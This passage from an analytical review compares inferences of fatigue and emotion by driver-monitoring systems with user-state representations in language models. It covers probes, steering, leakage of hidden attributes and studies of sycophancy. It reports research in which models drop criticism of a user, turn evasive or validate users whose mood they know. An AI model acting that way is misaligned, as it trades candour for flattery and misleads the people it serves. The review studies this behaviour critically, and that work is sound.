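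*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) later turned this into a theorem, proving that if the right answer to a task is inherently uncertain, any features that help with the task must also leak information about something else. Drowsiness detection probably meets this condition, since drivers' reports, raters' judgments and eyelid measurements often disagree. But the leaked information need not be about emotion; a fatigue detector could leak the driver's age instead.

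### What stored recordings make possible

Eye-tracking records are the best-studied case. A 2020 review by Kröger, Lutz and Müller lists what such data may contain, including identity, age, personality, drug use, emotional state, fears and sexual preferences. *Characterizing Personality from Eye-Tracking* (2026) describes one of the studies behind such claims, in which a classifier estimated the personality of people who wore eye trackers while walking and shopping.

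Researchers have had some success with the inferences listed above, but not every camera can support them. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) points out that many of the inferences depend on knowing what the person was looking at. A log that records only "road", "mirror" or "lap" leaves out most of that information. Adding video of the road, as *EyeCue* does to detect distraction, would supply some of it, so improving a distraction detector this way could also make its records more revealing.

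Driver monitoring cameras record more than where the driver is looking, and the driver system in the European Commission's draft tracks the same things as the game that infers anger. A manufacturer could therefore probably add emotion estimates to an existing cabin camera just by changing its software, though the evidence on inferring emotion from faces gives little reason to trust those estimates.

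Wristband recordings have other uses too. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, Shahriar (2025) trained models on recordings of ten students under exam stress to sort the students into high and low scorers. With five students in each group, a model could do well just by recognising individuals, and an employer who bought such a tool might not know that.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to process everything on the device and send out only an alert. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for wristbands. Liu and Ning cite a stress model small enough for a wearable's chip that scored 86 percent, against 89 percent for a model 26 times its size. In another study they cite, storing the model's numbers at lower precision reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Neither figure comes from a car, but a car has room for a larger chip.

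This works only if nothing but the alert leaves the device. Some systems compute features locally and send them to a server, and Song and Shmatikov's probes exploited this arrangement. Alerts also reveal more as they accumulate. For example, a manager who sees a drowsiness alert every Monday morning is likely to speculate about how the driver spends weekends.

Discarding the raw data prevents anyone from searching it later, but it also removes evidence the driver could use in their defence. If the log records the driver as asleep and the video is gone, nobody can check whether the sun was in the driver's eyes. Discarding the data also conflicts with the record-keeping that Horiuchi proposes. One compromise would be to keep a few seconds of video around each alert, under the driver's control, and delete the rest.

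Deleting the training data doesn't undo what a network has learned. Song and Shmatikov adapted their gender network to recognise individuals using a small set of labelled photographs. The adapted network was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than a new network trained on the same photographs. The advantage varied by task, and adapting a network trained on medical records gave almost none.

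Companies can also store coarser data. For wearables this may protect little, since Hagos and colleagues classified arousal and valence about as well from four readings a second as from higher rates. *The Language of Looking* (2026), which converts eye movements into coarse codes, warns that even these codes could be used to estimate cognitive state and should not be considered anonymous.

The most ambitious remedy is to train the features to hide an attribute. During training, an opponent network tries to read the attribute from the features, and the main network learns to do its own task while making the opponent fail. The main network minimises this quantity, averaged over the training examples, while the opponent maximises it:

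γ × log p(attribute | features) − log p(task label | features)

Here *p* is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer, and γ sets how much hiding matters relative to the task. Song and Shmatikov measured the accuracy of both the task and a new probe, before and after hiding:

| Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy | Guessing the attribute |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
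| Gender from a face | Race | 90% → 90% | 62% → 53% | 43% |
| Gender from a face | Identity | 99% → 98% | 34% → 30% | 1% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 91% → 91% | 31% → 13% | 1% |
| Age from a tweet | Author | 76% → 58% | 38% → 34% | 7% |

Hiding information often had little downside but was rarely complete. A stronger attack first converted the features into a more readable form. This raised the figure for identity from 30 to 40 percent, which was higher than before the hiding.

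Song and Shmatikov conclude that hiding cannot suppress such information, but one of their results is more encouraging. A method that makes the network discard as much information about its input as possible cut the probe's accuracy on scene type to 2 percent, close to guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by less than two points. On a face recognition task, the same method cut the main accuracy from 77 to 30 percent. The loss evidently depends on how much the task and the attribute rely on the same details, and these figures don't show how large it would be for drowsiness and emotion.

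The method can hide only attributes that someone has listed and labelled. To keep a fatigue detector's features from revealing anger, a manufacturer would have to collect faces labelled as angry and train an opponent to recognise them, which means building an emotion recogniser. If the labels came from posed scowls, the features would hide posed scowls but might still reveal other expressions of anger.

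### A test for a fatigue detector

A regulator could use a probe, a tool that researchers also use on language models, to test whether a finished fatigue detector's features reveal another state, such as anger.

1. Record people who took no part in training the detector, both rested and short of sleep, in situations that make them angry or pleasantly excited. Collect their own ratings, and match the two emotions for arousal.
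2. Run the recordings through the detector without changing it, and save its features.
3. Train one probe on the features and another on the raw signal, and test both on people neither has seen.
4. Train a further probe on the detector's final fatigue score alone.

Without matching for arousal, a probe could succeed by detecting a racing heart, as it could with WESAD. Varying sleep and emotion independently keeps the probe from using tiredness as a clue to anger. The probe on the final score measures how much the output alone reveals.

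The probes also have to be strong enough. Song and Shmatikov recovered much more from censored features than earlier researchers had, partly because they used a stronger probe. The detector computes its features from the raw signal, so the features cannot contain more information about anger than the signal does. If the probe on the features scores higher than the probe on the raw signal, the raw-signal probe was too weak.

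Suppose half the recordings show anger, so guessing scores 50 percent, and the probe on the raw signal scores 75 percent. If the probe had also scored 50 percent, we would learn little about the detector from the test, because either the signal carried no information about anger or the labels were wrong. That could easily happen, since faces and heartbeats identify particular emotions poorly.

If the probe on the features scores about 50, the detector has discarded information about anger that it could have kept. This would be the best result for the view that physical states form a separate category, because a regulator could then ask manufacturers to show that their fatigue detectors carry information about fatigue and little else. It would not count against the view that fatigue is already mental, which rests on what tiredness is. A manager could also still read the fatigue score as laziness,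 which is the concern of those who draw the line by what is claimed about a detector's output and how it is used.

If the probe scores close to 75, the label "physical" fits the detector's output but not all of its internal features. Fatigue still wouldn't be a mental state, just as finding race in a gender network doesn't make gender a kind of race. But many fatigue detectors could then fall under the European Commission's footnote on capability. Horiuchi's rules depend on claims and use, so they wouldn't cover the features while they were stored unused on a server, whereas UNESCO's approach could cover them from the start.

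A score of 60 is perhaps more likely than either extreme, and a regulator would have to decide in advance how much leakage to accept.

Even a high score would not show that the detector uses anger to judge fatigue. Researchers could test this by comparing angry and calm drivers who react equally quickly and have slept equally long. If the angry drivers consistently got different fatigue scores, mood would be affecting the detector's output as well as its features.

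## What language models represent about a user's state

A fatigue detector uses recordings of a person's body, while a text chatbot has only the user's words and perhaps the time of day. Even so, its replies often fit the user's mood. Researchers use probes to test whether the chatbot's language model contains an estimate of the user's state before it writes a reply.

### One message and no sensor

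Suppose a programmer types to a chatbot, "Third time I've asked, it's still broken, and I haven't slept since yesterday." The programmer reports not having slept, but a reader has to infer anything else about the programmer's state.

| Estimate | Reported or inferred | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Has not slept | Reported | The programmer wrote it |
| Is tired | Inferred | People who miss a night's sleep usually are |
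| Is frustrated | Inferred | People who have to ask three times usually are |
| Believes the code should work by now | Inferred | "Still" suggests that they expected a fix |
| Intends to keep going | Inferred | Someone who had given up would have little reason to write |

The programmer may be exaggerating to get a better answer, so the report can be false. But a system only needs to understand the sentence to extract the report, while the other estimates also require knowing how people usually behave.

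A camera in a car can measure drooping eyelids as evidence of tiredness, but eyelid measurements don't show what the driver believes about the brakes. A language model reading the programmer's message infers both tiredness and belief from a few words and from patterns it learned from other people's writing. Lost sleep causes tiredness through biology, while "still" points to a belief only through the way people use language, but a model trained on text learned both connections from text. The model therefore uses the same kind of evidence for both states, but researchers would check its estimates differently. They can time how quickly the programmer falls asleep, but they have to ask about the belief.

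### How to look for a state inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers. A user-state representation is information in these numbers that tracks the user's condition, feelings, beliefs or aims.

To find one, researchers label a set of messages with the state they are interested in, run the messages through the model and record the activity. They train a probe to predict the labels from the activity, then test it on messages it has not seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

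score = **v** · **h** + b

Here **h** is the activity, **v** is the list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and moving the activity along it raises the score. Researchers can then steer the model, which means changing the activity while the model writes:

**h**(steered) = **h** + α**v**

A positive steering coefficient α strengthens the model's representation of the state, and a negative one weakens it. If steering towards "the user is frustrated" makes the replies more apologetic, the direction can affect what the model writes. If the replies do not change, the probe may have found information that the model does not use.

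### Emotion in the user's words

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) looked for representations of emotion in seven models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. They assembled about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts, each labeled anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. They trained small neural networks as probes on 90 percent of the texts and tested them on a balanced sample of the rest, where random guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time.

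Probes on the final layer identified the emotion correctly 72 percent of the time for the smallest Qwen model and 81 percent for the largest. When asked to name the emotion, the same models were right 51 and 79 percent of the time. The smallest model's activity therefore seems to contain more information about emotion than its answers do, although the probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples.

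In a mid-sized Qwen model, a probe's accuracy at identifying emotion rose from 14 percent at the input to 64 percent a quarter of the way through the layers, and peaked at 80 percent three-quarters of the way through. The probe looked only at the last token, which at the input contains nothing about the words before it, so the low starting figure does not show that those words carried no emotion.

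The probe could also detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the model's reply. Anger and fear stayed detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. But a reply to an angry person tends to stay soothing throughout, so the probe may have detected the tone of the reply rather than a retained representation of the user's emotion.

The labels are the weakest part of the study, because a larger Qwen model assigned them all and no writer said what they felt. The 81 percent therefore measures agreement with that model about how a text sounds. More than half of the emotional texts were neutral comments the model had rewritten to add an emotion, or posts it had invented, so nobody had felt those emotions. One message the paper presents as an example of sadness reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

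The state a language model infers from text may differ from what the writer felt, just as listeners' ratings of recorded monologues differed from what the speakers felt. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites research in which language models judged how people see their situations. The models' judgements matched those of outsiders more closely than they matched the people's own reports.

### What the user wants

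A chatbot could correctly recognise that a programmer is frustrated but misjudge whether they want a fix or sympathy. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied such estimates in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The researchers prompted models to score messages from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user is seeking emotional support, information or validation. Another of the nine, that the user is right, does not describe the user's state.

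They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activity of two Llama models, using 10,000 messages for training and 2,500 for testing. On the larger model, the probes accounted for 64 percent of the variation in scores on average, and 91 percent for emotional support. For telling high scores from low ones, the average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.85, depending on which model supplied the scores. This test was easier because it excluded messages with scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

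A probe might succeed just by recognising a style of writing. To check, the researchers made two versions of each of 300 messages, one with an instruction to assume that the user was, for example, seeking emotional support, and one with an instruction to assume that the user was not. The two versions share almost all their words, yet 61 of the 63 probes gave significantly higher scores to the first.

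Steering mostly had the expected effects. Replies became more validating when Cheng and colleagues strengthened the assumption that the user wanted support or validation, and less validating when they weakened it. They expected strengthening "the user is seeking objectivity" to reduce sycophancy, but it made replies more hedged. A probe is named after its labels, and that name does not guarantee how steering along its direction will change replies. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture features of language that merely correlate with an assumption, and that their results do not establish a single internal state behind each score.

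Models, not users, again assigned the scores. Three people, who had not written the messages either, rated 90 of them. The best models' scores matched these ratings with an AUC of about 0.72, which is better than chance but far from close agreement.

The models may also have learned what people want from each other instead of what they want from a chatbot. For messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94 percent of participants' answers named validation or emotional support when the message was meant for a person, but only 58 percent did when it was meant for an AI. The models scored such messages high on seeking validation. The comparison is rough because participants judged what someone else was seeking when the message was meant for a person, but imagined asking the question themselves when it was meant for an AI.

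### Whose emotion it is

Activity in a language model that looks like fear could represent the user's fear, the tone of the coming reply or the danger of the situation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

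In one test, a user writes that they feel great because Tylenol, a painkiller, has taken away all their pain. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" vector, although the user is equally cheerful in both versions. This shows that the vector tracked the danger rather than the user's feelings. If activity along the "worried" vector rose when a model processed the programmer's message, it could likewise reflect the risks of working without sleep.

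Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions in the model's activity for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so the model can represent an angry user and a calm reply at the same time. But the same directions worked when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters, and they found no representation reserved for the user.

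The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, so the researchers trained another probe to find an emotion that a speaker keeps throughout a conversation, even while talking about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was correct 76 percent of the time when the speaker was hiding the emotion and 39 percent when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

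These results bear on *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, in which the philosophers Keeling and Street (2026) argue that a language model maintains a "folk psychological model" of the user, an everyday picture of what the person thinks, feels and wants. As evidence, they quote the emotion study's statement that a model "can effectively track functional emotional states of entities in its context window" (the text the model can draw on at one time). The original sentence gives only the assistant as an example of such an entity, and Keeling and Street add the user in brackets.

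The emotion vectors also respond to users' messages. In one experiment, a text described two people with different emotions, and when it later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. A model could retrieve a programmer's frustration in the same way when it becomes relevant, but the study found no good evidence that models keep a continuous record of a user's mood.

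### Beliefs and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who used linear probes to decode beliefs from a model's activity. Altering that activity changed how well the model did on tasks that require working out what someone else believes. The beliefs were those of characters in stories, though, not users.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies a task closer to a conversation with a user, in which a model has to learn over five rounds which flights a user prefers. An ideal reasoner would start with a guess about the user's preferences and revise it by Bayes' rule after each round. The study uses linear probes to decode estimates of these preferences from the model's activity, and finds that they are consistent with the ideal reasoner's estimates. It also looks for the revisions, by comparing the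 change in activity between two rounds with the change in the ideal estimate. Checking the recommendations alone would not be enough, because a model can recommend the right flight from a wrong estimate.

The labels in this study are calculated, so they do not depend on anyone's impression of the text. But a preference for certain flights is a simpler target than the programmer's belief that the code should work by now. The programmer could hold that belief for many reasons, and there is no formula for the correct label.

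A model's estimates of a person's beliefs and emotions may also be connected. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's representation of how a person judged a situation, and the emotion the model inferred changed. If the two estimates are connected, a model that represented the programmer as expecting the bug to take days might infer less frustration from the same three requests. In Lazarus and Folkman's theory, people's stress similarly depends on how they judge a situation.

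### What a successful probe leaves open

Words alone carry a good deal of information about emotion, even without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on which other words it tends to appear near. Averaging these lists across a text ignores word order, but the averages still distinguished twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. A probe could therefore detect the programmer's tiredness because "slept" often appears near words about exhaustion, even if the model did not represent the programmer as tired.

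One way to test this is to change a sentence's meaning while keeping most of its words. "I have slept since yesterday" and "I haven't slept since yesterday" have nearly the same word average. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it, activity was similar in the early layers, but activity for the negated version had dropped to near zero by the late layers. Word averages would not easily explain that result or the effect of the Tylenol dose. Barenholtz accepts that language models outperform the averages, sometimes by a wide margin, and that the averages cannot account for the effects of steering.

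A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its reply, much as the gender network described earlier contained information about race. Steering can show that a direction affects the reply, but researchers may shift the model's activations along it further than any real message would. To learn whether the model normally uses the direction, they would also have to remove it and check whether ordinary replies get worse.

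### Tiredness and pain beside emotion and belief

None of these studies compares how a model represents a user's fatigue or physical pain with how it represents the same user's emotions and beliefs.

The study of 171 emotions partly covers fatigue, because its list includes "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out". Their vectors grouped with those for "bored", "depressed" and "resigned". This is only weak evidence that the model treats tiredness as a feeling, because the researchers chose every word on the list as an emotion concept and did not include hunger or fever for comparison. The vectors also vary mainly by valence and arousal, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports. Tiredness and boredom are both unpleasant and low in arousal, which could explain the grouping by itself. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent fatigue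 and physical discomfort as such, but did not study this.

The closest comparison for pain is in *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which tested sentences about pain against sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events and harmless sensations such as sunlight on the skin. In each of 25 models, it found a direction that separated the pain sentences from the rest, with AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. Sentences about injuries that did not hurt scored below the pain sentences but above the other comparison sentences, so the direction responds partly to injury but mainly to pain, a distinction doctors also make.

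The study still doesn't compare body with mind, because its "pain" includes grief, humiliation and being forced to act against one's values. The pain direction also activated when someone aimed harm at the model, but not when a user was suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. If a model represents a user's backache, it probably does so somewhere else. Word associations may also explain part of the result, since Barenholtz separated the same kinds of sentences using word averages alone, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88.

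A direct comparison would need writers whose states the researchers knew from something other than the text:

1. Ask people to fix a program with a chatbot's help, half of them after a normal night and half after a night without sleep. Within each half, give some people a chatbot that keeps failing, to frustrate them, and lead some to believe that the error is in their own code.
2. At intervals, have everyone rate their tiredness and frustration, say where they think the error is, and take a short reaction test.
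3. Train separate probes for slow reactions, felt tiredness, frustration and belief on the same model's activity. Test them on new people and compare them with word averages, first on complete messages and then with every reported state removed.
4. Steer along each direction in turn, and ask the model how tired and frustrated the user is and what the user believes.

A second version could replace lost sleep with pain from a hot pad on the leg.

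If steering a model along its tiredness direction changed only its estimate of the user's tiredness, and the other directions were equally specific, the model would be representing the states separately. If the same steering also raised its estimate of the user's frustration but did not change its estimate of the user's beliefs, the model would be separating feelings from beliefs and grouping tiredness with feelings. Neither result would settle whether tiredness is a mental state, because the way a model organises information might not match what the states are.

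Removing the reported states could change the results a great deal. A programmer who missed a night's sleep may word a technical question much as usual, so the model might have no usable estimate of tiredness unless the programmer mentions it.

### When the user speaks

If the programmer says the message aloud, it carries bodily signals again, such as pitch, pace, pauses and perhaps a yawn. Some systems transcribe the speech and pass only the words to the language model, so the model has the same evidence as before. Others give the model the audio, so "I'm fine" in a slow, flat voice can lead to a different estimate from "I'm fine" in a lively one. The extra signals can also bring the system under the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

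More signals do not guarantee a better estimate, since the best estimates in the earlier test on recorded monologues came from transcripts.

Researchers could test whether a voice system relies on the speaker's voice or words by recording one person saying the programmer's sentence twice, once rested and once after a night awake. If the estimate of tiredness differed between the recordings, the system would be using the voice, much as a driver monitoring system uses the eyelids. If the estimate stayed the same, the system would be relying on the words, and it would rate a rested person who said them as a joke as just as tired as someone who had been up all night.

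## What models do with an inferred user state

A language model can use its estimate of a user's state to help, for example by giving shorter steps to someone who seems exhausted. The estimate can also lead it to give a worse answer, for example by leaving out criticism that a lonely person needs to hear. If guesses about fatigue and guesses about feelings lead to different mistakes, the distinction between physical and mental states matters for how a model should behave. Most of the evidence so far is about feelings.

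### How a user's mood changes the answer

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether models become more sycophantic when they have information about how a user feels. They took 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 400 posts that defend unpopular opinions. Seven models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded to each post under three conditions:

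1. The prompt asked for an evaluation of the post and presented it as someone else's.
2. The post appeared as the user's own message, with no instruction.
3. The post appeared as the user's own message, and the model also received a sentence saying that the user had recently felt angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone they disliked at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury to convict. A model asked to evaluate the narrator described this as highly unethical. When the user was the juror, the model wrote more gently that jurors should be impartial. When the user was also sad, it wrote that feeling some satisfaction was understandable.

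Models often dropped their criticism when the post was presented as the user's own. Claude did so in 28 percent of the conflicts where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and Llama 3.3 did so in 46 percent. The models rarely became harsher. Some of the difference between the two conditions may be harmless, because only the first asked for an evaluation.

The effect of mood doesn't have that problem, since only the sentence about feelings changed. On average, loneliness raised the share of criticisms that models dropped by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini's share rose by at least 17 points for every feeling. Claude's share changed little when the mood was given as background information, but rose by 16 points when users themselves wrote that they were distressed.

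Joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, even though a joyful user doesn't need protecting from criticism. This suggests that much of the effect is unrelated to vulnerability. Perhaps any personal detail makes a model gentler. The study didn't test a neutral detail, such as a recent house move, so its results can't confirm or rule this out.

On the unpopular opinions, models tended to become evasive rather than agreeable when the user's mood was negative. Anger made GPT-4o switch from disagreeing to taking no position 63 percentage points more often, although it had initially disagreed with only about 38 of the opinions. Some replies restated the user's view and called the issue complex, while others responded to the least controversial part of the post. DeepSeek often validated the user's presumed feelings instead of assessing the opinion, and GPT-5 sometimes asked open-ended questions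 that led away from it.

Li and colleagues also cite an experiment on factual questions, where signs of sadness made models less accurate and more willing to accept a user's mistakes. Their own study covered seven states, none of them tiredness or pain, and told the models the user's mood instead of having them infer it. In ordinary use, a model could infer the wrong mood and withhold criticism because of it.

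### Whether a model gives the same estimate twice

A model that adapts to a user's mood should at least estimate the same mood from the same words. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested this on 15 calls to a Polish-language call centre, divided into 552 segments. They gave the audio and a transcript to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each model four times on the same material. The models scored 213 measures, ranging from the number of words in a turn to the caller's emotional state.

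To summarise how repeatable each measure was, the researchers used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between runs on the same segment (both as mean squares), and k is the number of runs. An ICC of 1 means every run gave the same scores, and an ICC near 0 means the segments differ no more than chance variation between runs would produce. If B is 9, W is 1 and there are four runs, the ICC is 8/12, or 0.67.

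Only 31 of the 213 measures reached 0.9 in all three models, and many of those were counts of words, sentences or turns. Estimates of how pleasant the speaker's state was scored fairly well, at 0.88 to 0.93. Estimates of how much the speaker's arousal had shifted scored between −0.05 and 0.17, so a second run would have given an almost unrelated answer. A chatbot that changed its tone based on those arousal estimates would mostly be responding to random variation between runs.

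Stable measures can still differ between models. Of the 31 stable measures, only 9 had nearly identical values in all three models. Averaging four runs made 89 measures stable, but only 19 of these had nearly identical values across the models.

Even perfect agreement would not show that a caller was in the state the models reported. Suppose a caller who is hard of hearing speaks loudly, and every model treats loudness as anger. Each run of each model will report anger, and the ICC will be excellent. Models from different companies can easily share this mistake because they are trained on similar text and recordings. Measures of intention had an average ICC between 0.78 and 1.00, but nobody asked the callers what they intended, so the accuracy of these measures was not tested.

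Krzemińska and colleagues deliberately left accuracy out, arguing that people are not a stable reference point for interpreting states. That is too pessimistic for some purposes. A caller can say afterward whether they were annoyed, and although the answer may be wrong, it is better evidence than a second run of the same model. But they are right that repeatability comes first, because a score that changes from run to run can't be a good estimate of anything about the caller.

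### Detecting distress to protect the user

The strongest argument for inferring a user's state is that some people are in danger and don't say so. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. From these figures, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

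Detecting states this rare produces many false alarms, as detecting anger did among the airline passengers. If a detector caught 90 percent of the users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented), only about 12 percent of its flags would be right. OpenAI says a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and it accepts that trade-off. The trade-off is plainly worth it if a flag leads to a reply that is kinder than necessary and mentions a helpline, but it is harder to defend if a flag leads to a refusal or a message to someone else.

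More than 170 clinicians helped the company revise its model. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders rated 91 percent of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 77 percent for the previous version. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the figure rose from 27 to 92 percent. Clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. These figures describe the quality of the replies, not how many of the flagged users were in danger.

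OpenAI has since made ChatGPT's inferences broader and longer-lasting. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had already announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a long conversation, including signs that a user intends to harm someone else. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes that make these signs available in later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and 52 percent in cases of harm to others. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

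Since May 2026, adult users have also been able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious risk. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, this is easier to justify than an alert nobody agreed to. But NPR found the feature hard to discover. When a producer asked ChatGPT about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested the producer might be thinking of another app. A psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic told NPR that people considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

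Detecting crises also misses problems that build up slowly, because a person can come to depend on a chatbot over months without writing a single message that looks like an emergency. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 people in the United States who relied on chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork and drifted into confiding. One realised this only after wondering "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" OpenAI's tests now cover emotional reliance, which partly answers the criticism.

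### What the laboratories' rules cover

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI made four of its aims more explicit. Models should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond with care to possible signs of delusion or mania, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The last aim requires a model to infer a person's state, since an indirect sign is not a plain statement. None of the four covers a user who merely seems tired or annoyed.

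More general principles have to cover ordinary moods. OpenAI says in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. That favours telling users when a guess about their mood changes the answer they get, since they can't object to it otherwise.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models rely more openly on judgement. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against one another in no set order, and identifies privacy, autonomy and individual wellbeing as core values. Claude therefore has to balance noticing that a user is struggling, for the sake of their wellbeing, with respecting their privacy by not prying. These principles apply equally to guesses about fatigue and guesses about anger.

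### Adapting, telling or asking about fatigue

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot at three in the morning for a command to delete old backups. The messages are short and full of typos, which could come from tiredness, anger or a faulty keyboard. If the model's best guess is tiredness, it could adapt its response without mentioning the guess, tell the programmer "you seem tired", or ask whether they are tired.

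| | Accuracy | Candour | Privacy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt silently | The user cannot correct a wrong guess | Good only if the answer leaves nothing out | The guess stays hidden, but the company may store it | Saves effort when the guess is right |
| Say "you seem tired" | The user can correct it | The guess is in the open | The guess becomes part of the chat record | Useful to someone who hadn't noticed, irritating to others |
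| Ask | The user supplies the answer | Good if the answer still follows | Depends on the question | Costs an extra message |

Silent adaptation works well when the model only adds something. For example, it could give a tired programmer a command that first lists the files it will delete. This is sensible for an alert programmer too, so a wrong guess does little harm. Adaptation works badly when the model leaves out something important, such as a warning that the whole backup system is unsafe. If the model withholds the warning because the problem seems too much for a tired person, the programmer has no way of knowing. Li and colleagues suggest training models to keep an empathetic tone separate from their judgement of what the user has said or done, which would allow gentler wording but not the omission.

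Telling the programmer what the model has inferred corrects some mistakes but may cause others. Krzemińska and colleagues review research in which people who knew that a system was analysing them stopped communicating naturally and tried to make a good impression. Saying "You seem tired" could therefore make the model's next guess worse. Saying nothing can also cause problems, because the same review reports that people trust a system less when they discover that it has personalised its behaviour using information they didn't know they were revealing.

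The model can give the programmer the safer command first and then offer the quick one. An exhausted person may not want another question, and GPT-5's replies to unpopular opinions show that questions can be a way of avoiding an answer. If the model does ask, a question about what the programmer wants is usually better than one about how they feel. For example, "Do you want the quick command or the one with a check?" gets the information the model needs without asking about the person's health.

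### The same choice for anger and hidden intentions

Adapting silently is riskier when the model guesses that the user is angry. Suppose the programmer wrongly insists that the backup software is at fault. A model that has classified them as angry may stop disagreeing, as GPT-4o did with unpopular opinions, and the programmer will waste the night on the wrong problem. Saying "you seem angry" is candid, but it moves the conversation from the complaint to the person and may annoy someone who was calm. Because anger is about something, it is more useful to ask what went wrong. The answer helps whether or not the programmer is angry, and the model never has to name the emotion.

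A hidden intention is harder to handle than tiredness. If the programmer asks how to copy the company's code to a private drive, they may be planning to take it to a competitor, or they may have permission to work from home. If the model gives a vague answer without saying why, an honest programmer gets poor help and no chance to explain. Saying "You seem to be planning to steal this" accuses the programmer on thin evidence. The model can be candid about the request instead, by explaining that copying the code without permission could be illegal. It can also ask about the programmer's intention, which lets an honest person explain, but someone with a bad intention has a strong reason to lie, whereas a tired programmer usually has little reason to hide their tiredness from a chatbot.

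When a user may be in danger, a model can be right to name the state it infers. In one example OpenAI published, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and that they are very stressed and need help. The model's reply describes the user as clearly scared, denies that any aircraft can steal thoughts, suggests people to contact and asks what feels most frightening. Inferring fear is a small step from what the user has already reported, so it intrudes little. The reply also shows that a model can sympathise with a user's fear while contradicting the belief behind it.

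### Whether "tired" is a safer guess than "angry"

One side of the dispute holds that guesses about fatigue are safer because they reveal less. Tiredness passes, nearly everyone experiences it, and it doesn't show what a person thinks of their employer. Wrongly guessing that someone is tired is also less insulting than wrongly guessing that they are angry or dishonest. On this view, a model may reasonably act on weak evidence of fatigue but should need stronger evidence before acting on a guess about anger or intention.

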